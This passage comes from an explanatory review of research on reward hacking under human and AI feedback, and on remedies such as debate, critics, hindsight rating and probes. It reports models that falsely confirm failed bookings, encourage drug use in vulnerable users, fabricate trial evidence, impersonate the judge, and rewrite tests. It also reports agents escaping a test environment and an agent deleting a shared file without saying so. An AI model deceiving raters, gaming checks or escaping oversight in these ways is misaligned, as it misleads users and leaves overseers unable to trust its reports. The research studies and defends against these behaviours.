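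OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. The case is good evidence that a company can train and release a model that pleases people but does less of what the company wanted. It is weaker evidence that models deceive evaluators, because a user may enjoy flattery and still judge the answer's quality correctly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied more harmful behaviour in simulation. Carroll is also one of the three critics. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

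In one setting, a user asks for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Admitting the error tended to bring bad ratings. The policy learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. It behaved much like the software agent in Lang and colleagues' example, which hid a failed installation from its log, but nobody gave this policy a ready-made option to hide the failure.

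In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and some would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when the researchers reduced these users to 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them from background details about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they average over ordinary prompts, which rarely trigger the behaviour.

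Two safeguards gave mixed results:

- **Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on the tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the conversations.** A second model removed conversations that it judged harmful before the policy trained on them. This often helped. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

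Hired raters are harder to exploit in this way because a policy usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate answers themselves, their messages reveal a good deal about the person giving the rating.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made them reward bad behaviour. They argue that their result would hold even if only a small minority of real users behaved this way. They also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support. A year later, Carroll helped write the critique of that study.

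### Rewarding a change of mind

In all these cases, persuasion was a side effect of seeking approval. Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded persuasion directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), using records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The policy plays the prosecutor, receives a fixed list of evidence and argues for conviction over three rounds. Another language model plays the juror and gives its probability of convicting after each round. The reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because the evidence is fixed, any claim without a basis in the list counts as a fabrication.

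Against a stubborn juror, who starts at a 10% chance of convicting, the policies made about one fabricated claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The smaller of the two main policies (4 billion parameters) raised the juror's probability of convicting by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after, and the larger (8 billion) raised it by 0.37 before and 0.86 after. The trained policies also fabricated more when the researchers tested them on selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of their training. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

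Wei and colleagues then asked the policies whether their own fabricated claims were true. Policies from later in training wrongly accepted more of the same claims, and did even worse when asked in the role of prosecutor. Some of the fabrication therefore looks like confusion about the evidence rather than claims the policy could identify as false. But teaching a policy to recognise fabrications almost perfectly hardly changed how often it used misleading or coercive tactics. Penalising each such tactic cut their number by more than half, but persuasion then improved much less.

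A language model played the juror throughout, and the same model decided which claims were fabricated. Six fabricated claims per game swayed that model, but the experiment did not test whether they would sway a human juror.

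## What helps raters, and what happens when automatic checks replace them

Some raters misjudge answers because they lack evidence or time, and others because they rate an answer before its consequences appear. Researchers have tried to fix each of these problems, and in some tasks they have replaced raters with automatic checks.

### Showing raters more

Invented quotations fooled many of the hurried raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a set-up that exposes such quotations. Judges had to answer questions from the same QuALITY set without seeing the story. Two copies of a language model that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified only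 if it matched. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer.

For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, produced the best results. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

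Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the model judges less accurate with a single adviser, but more accurate in debates, because debaters improved more when defending the correct answer. The single adviser is closer to ordinary RLHF, where one policy is trained to win approval and no other model argues the other side.

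The method depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that debate helps only when one side knows more than the other.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave raters written critiques of code. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that raters could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers then used RLHF to train a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that raters ranked highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also caught more of the inserted bugs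 than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked as flawless. Contractors reviewed the answers it flagged, using its critiques, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

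CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of these and caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained on the assisted ratings would write better code. They warn that critics may introduce their own consistent biases, which collecting more ratings would not cancel out.

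Help can even lead raters to a wrong answer they would have avoided alone. In a case from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), all three raters who worked alone chose the correct option, A. Three others used an AI system that broke the question into parts and favoured option B with 80% confidence. All three chose B, and they took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for the raters without help. The researchers selected the case for its large effect, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

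### Training against a judge who hears a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy to win over an assisted judge, which neither Khan and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues had done. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model as the rater. The judge was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed while a stronger model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

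In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge assessed it eight times. The reward r was the share of verdicts that favoured the solution. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which argued against the solution and received 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the policy soon learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and reward rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6% and a policy trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the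 gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time because its long critiques swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one.

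When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic fabricated quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. The researchers also had the judge compare two solutions, as is usual in RLHF, but without a critic. The policy learned to exploit that judge even faster than in the baseline.

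This is the best evidence so far that help for a judge can keep working when a model is trained against that judge. The problems were all mathematical, with definite answers, and the judge was a model. Human raters might resist the impersonation more easily, or they might fall for other tricks.

### Asking for the rating later

A rater who judges advice as soon as it is given has to predict how it will turn out, and the policy can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

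The payoffs in their shopping experiment show why the timing of ratings matters. Suppose a television lacks a feature the shopper wants, but the chatbot's false claim leaves the shopper 80% sure the feature is there. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, buying it looks worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Once the shopper discovers the truth, the purchase is worth −1. An honest answer that leads to no purchase is worth 0 at both times. The false claim therefore scores 0.6 points higher than the honest answer if the shopper rates it immediately, but 1 point lower if the shopper rates it after discovering the truth.

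Across three simulated advice tasks and experiments with people, Liang and colleagues found that RLHS led to significantly better choices than ordinary RLHF and kept satisfaction high. They also found some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks. However, they expect a simple simulation to miss consequences that unfold over many stages. Waiting also doesn't help if the outcome never exposes the error. For example, a rater who never learns that a quotation was false has no reason to mark it down later.

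### Modelling what raters can see

If raters can't get a fuller view, a developer might still correct for what they can't see. Ordinary RLHF treats a comparison of two logs as a comparison of the events behind them. Lang and colleagues, whose theorem describes how partial views favour deception, also tested a variant that accounts for the rater's beliefs. This variant fits rewards to the rater's choices by assuming that the rater values each log at the average reward of the events they think might lie behind it.

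Lang and colleagues tried it on the two CUDA settings and on a second task, in which an agent installs NumPy, a Python package. A successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the rater dislikes long logs.

| Case | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware variant | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, trusting rater | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
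| CUDA, suspicious rater | Show errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, trusting rater | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, suspicious rater | Install with a long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The variant found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The comparisons therefore determine only the average reward for the two possibilities. If the rater thinks they are equally likely and the average is 11, the rater's choices fit rewards of 11 for both, but also 1 for showing errors and 21 for hiding them. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. In the NumPy cases, the comparisons are enough to determine the rewards.

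These tests used a simulated rater whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, where no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. But real raters' beliefs differ and don't cover every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the few features that affect the reward, but they have not yet tried this.

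### Looking for deception inside the model

A developer who doubts the raters' verdicts can look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. They adapted a method that uses the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI as a detector.

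The original probe had scored 99.3% AUROC on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, so chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. On the model trained with RLHF, the adapted probe did little better than chance, even though Wen and colleagues searched many settings and reported the best score.

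The dispute over the experiment affects how to interpret the probe's result more than it affects the score itself. The paper describes testing the probe on correct and incorrect programs, while the critics mainly object to the shortened stories in the reading task. But their critique raises the possibility that a policy gives wrong answers because it lacks the information to do better, in which case there may be no internal sign of deception for a probe to find. The same could be true of a small coding model that cannot tell that its program is wrong. The sleeper agent, by contrast, learned to switch behaviour when the trigger appeared. The probe's failure is therefore good evidence that a probe that works on a deliberately sabotaged model may not work on one trained with RLHF, but it is weak evidence that the RLHF model was hiding anything.

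### Replacing raters with automatic checks

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a final answer with the correct one. This removes the rater whom a policy could mislead. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with a verifiable reward was the most accurate.

Somebody still has to write the automatic check, however, so it can be a faulty reward, as the score in CoastRunners was. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward was an automatic check with only two easy tests per problem. Training on it barely improved correctness, whereas training on the full set of tests did improve it. Wang and colleagues describe gaps that more tests would not necessarily close. A check on the final answer ignores the reasoning, so a policy can guess the answer and invent the steps. A coding agent that can edit the test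 files may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an August 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. The article also reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

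Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and uses it to measure cheating in 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

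These rates do not show which training caused the cheating, because developers combine human feedback, automatic checks and safety training, and Gray Swan tests only the finished model. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, but it may differ from Gemini 3.8 Flash in much more than its rewards. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which has also studied cheating in tests, concluded that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour and that capability alone does not explain it. Training is therefore a likely cause of the differences between models, but the institute's conclusion does not link any model's rate to a particular kind of reward.

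### Layering safeguards

Because each remedy has gaps, Casper and colleagues advise developers to combine several safeguards whose failures are uncorrelated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the correlation matters. Suppose a developer uses ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

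Dung and Mai assessed seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, using argument and existing studies rather than new experiments. RLHF and RLAIF share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activations, are a better combination because only one of the seven conditions clearly defeats both. In that condition, a model behaves well in training but may apply what it learned dangerously in new situations. Wen and colleagues' failed probe is a reason for caution about this combination, because representation engineering also relies on finding the right signals in a model's activations.

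Casper and colleagues doubt that safeguards that fail independently of one another will be easy to find, since many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. CriticGPT, for example, learned to criticise code through RLHF, so errors in raters' judgement can also affect the tool meant to correct them.
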